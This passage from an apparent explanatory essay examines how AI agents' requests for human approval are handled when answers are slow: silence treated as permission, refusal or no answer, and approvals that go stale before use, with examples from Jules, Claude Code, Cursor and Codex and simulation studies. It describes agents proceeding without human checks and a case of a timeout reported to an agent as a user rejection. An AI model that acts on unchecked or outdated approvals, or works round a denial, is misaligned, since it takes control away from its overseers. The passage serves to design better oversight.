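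The distinction matters for ranking because an agent that keeps acting can do more damage every minute. Suppose a fifth agent sends Maya's customers 20 emails a minute while it waits to hear whether the discount code in them is correct. Delay is very harmful here, but she doesn't have to answer the question first, because this agent is easier to make safe than a car in the middle of a junction. She can stop the emails in a few seconds and then leave the question in the queue, where waiting does much less harm because the agent is paused.

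### Silence as permission

Letting an agent proceed if nobody answers its question within a time limit is appealing because most questions are minor and people take breaks. An agent that stops at 6 pm to ask about a time zone would otherwise do no work overnight. Jules, Google's coding agent, writes a plan before it starts coding. If the user goes elsewhere, the plan is eventually approved automatically, so there is "no need to babysit", according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*. A bad plan may waste some work, but the user can still review the resulting code.

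Google has also added a second agent that reviews plans when no person will. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports that this cut task failures by 9.5%. That is some evidence that an automatic reviewer is better than none, but it is little evidence about harmful actions, which differ from failed tasks.

In Maya's queue, a five-minute limit would let B, C and D go ahead while she was still working on A. The total for delay would be 40 + 0 + 5 + 15 = 60, half the best total so far. But nobody would have checked three of the four decisions, including one that deletes customer records.

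Whether that is acceptable depends on the request, so a single time limit for both B and D makes no sense. For D, going ahead at minute 5 saves 15 units. If the guess at the time zone is wrong one time in ten and redoing the report loses 50 units, the expected loss is 5 units, so D should go ahead. For B, waiting until minute 30 loses nothing, so going ahead sooner has no benefit to offset even a small chance of wrongly deleting records.

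A timer also lets more requests through when the reviewer is busiest. Letting more through may be reasonable, but a timer approves whatever the reviewer hasn't reached, while the rising threshold in Wang and Rachev's model drops the least risky cases first.

According to nocode.tech, users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, found in July 2026 that it had started using a timer of this kind to continue when they left a question unanswered, a change the release notes had not mentioned. The timer didn't apply to permission prompts, but some users had switched those off, so the question was their only check. Anthropic then changed the default so that questions wait for an answer. Users can still set a limit of 60 seconds, 5 minutes or 10 minutes, after which Claude Code continues with any options they have already selected, according to Anthropic's settings page.

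### Silence as refusal, or as no answer

Treating a request as refused if nobody answers within the time limit is safer for B, whose agent would keep the old copies. But the same rule can do harm in other cases. Refusing A would deny customers money they may be owed, and refusing a Waymo car at a dark traffic light would leave it in the road.

It can also mislead the agent. In the programming tool Cursor, a request to switch the agent into another mode expires after 15 seconds. If the user is in another window, Cursor reports this to the agent as a rejection by the user, according to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*. In *Switch Timer is useless*, one user complained that a timeout is not a rejection, and that this one blocked work they had already approved.

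In a worse case, a bug in Cursor returned unanswered questions to the agent as "skipped by the user" when the connection dropped. *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* describes how a user left eight questions open and got this result every time, after anything from 18 minutes to more than three hours. Another time, it happened while the user was typing an answer. Cursor's staff confirmed the bug in the same thread and say that since version 3.10 the agent keeps waiting.

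OpenAI's Codex treats a review that times out differently from a denial. An automatic reviewer can take over some of the approvals that would otherwise go to a person. If it runs out of time, Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. After a denial, the agent must find a safer way or ask the user, and must not look for a workaround. This seems right to me, because an agent needs to know whether to ask again later or drop the idea.

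Many products set no limit on how long an approval request can wait. Joshi found that four of five harnesses wait indefinitely for an answer. Anthropic lets developers who build on its agent software do the same, or shut the agent down and resume it when the answer comes. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a similar pause for agents built with its tools. For cybersecurity work, though, OpenAI tells developers to block the action if the review times out. The open-source agent OpenClaw refuses a request by default if no approval screen is available.

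Waiting forever avoids a wrong answer, but C's lock would still be blocking the shop the next morning. Joshi suggests a single reminder as a compromise. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises developers to send expired requests to a second reviewer or to management, or to fall back on a safe default, usually blocking the action. An example workflow from Cloudflare waits up to seven days for someone to approve an expense, which may be fine for an expense claim but would be far too long for a locked price list.

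The companies document these rules as features, and their pages report no test of which rule leads to better outcomes. A sensible proposal for Maya would be to let D continue after a few minutes, keep B waiting, and pass C to a colleague before minute 10.

### Approvals that have gone out of date

An answer can also arrive in time but become wrong before the agent acts on it. Suppose Maya approves B's deletion at minute 30, but the agent takes another hour to get to it. In that hour a colleague discovers that 200 customers are missing from the new database, so Maya's approval is no longer correct.

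Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how often this happens in five simulated systems that adjust themselves, such as a wireless sensor network. They rechecked actions that were acceptable when a checker approved them and found that, eight simulation steps later, between 3.4% and 24.7% were no longer acceptable, depending on the system.

Their remedy gives each approval its own lifetime, roughly the distance to the safety limit divided by how fast the reading has been changing. For example, the sensor network is allowed to lose at most 10% of its data. If it is losing 6%, and that figure has been changing by about one percentage point a step, the approval lasts four steps, after which the system falls back on another action. The rule cut the share of outdated approvals to between 0% and 1.8%.

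A rule could achieve that by blocking nearly everything, so its effect on performance matters too. Shraga and colleagues measured this effect only for the sensor network. The average score was −960 both with no expiry rule and with their rule, but −1,200 when every approval expired after the same fixed time. This is decent evidence against a single time limit, but it comes from one simulator. None of the tests included human reviewers, and a simulation step could correspond to a second or an hour.

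They also tested approvals by four language models in the sensor network. Between 11.5% and 36.8% of those approvals were invalid by the time they were used. These figures combine approvals that were wrong from the start with approvals that went out of date, just as triage errors can be confused with deterioration.

Other designs recheck the approval when the agent is about to act. In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), an approval covers one execution of one action and lapses if the target, the amount or the state of the system has changed. *Right to History* (2026) sends an approved action back through all the permission checks, because permissions may have changed during the wait. It also treats a timeout as a rejection. Overslash gives an approved action 15 minutes to run. Joshi's harness cancels every open request when the user stops the agent, and Joshi has tested that a late click on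 "Allow" then does nothing.

The main argument against rechecking is that it can wear people out. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that people who tire of repeatedly approving the same thing start to grant broad permissions that the software remembers. That would leave them with less control than an occasional stale approval does.

Software should probably do the rechecking and bring back only the approvals for which something has changed. Suppose 100 of Maya's approvals have been sitting unused and 10 no longer hold. Reviewing all 100 again would take her 1,000 minutes, and reviewing only the 10 would take 100. For B, the approval could record that every customer appears in both databases, and the agent could count them again just before it deletes anything. The count would catch the 200 missing customers but would miss a lawyer's letter, delivered that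 afternoon, asking the shop to keep all its old records.
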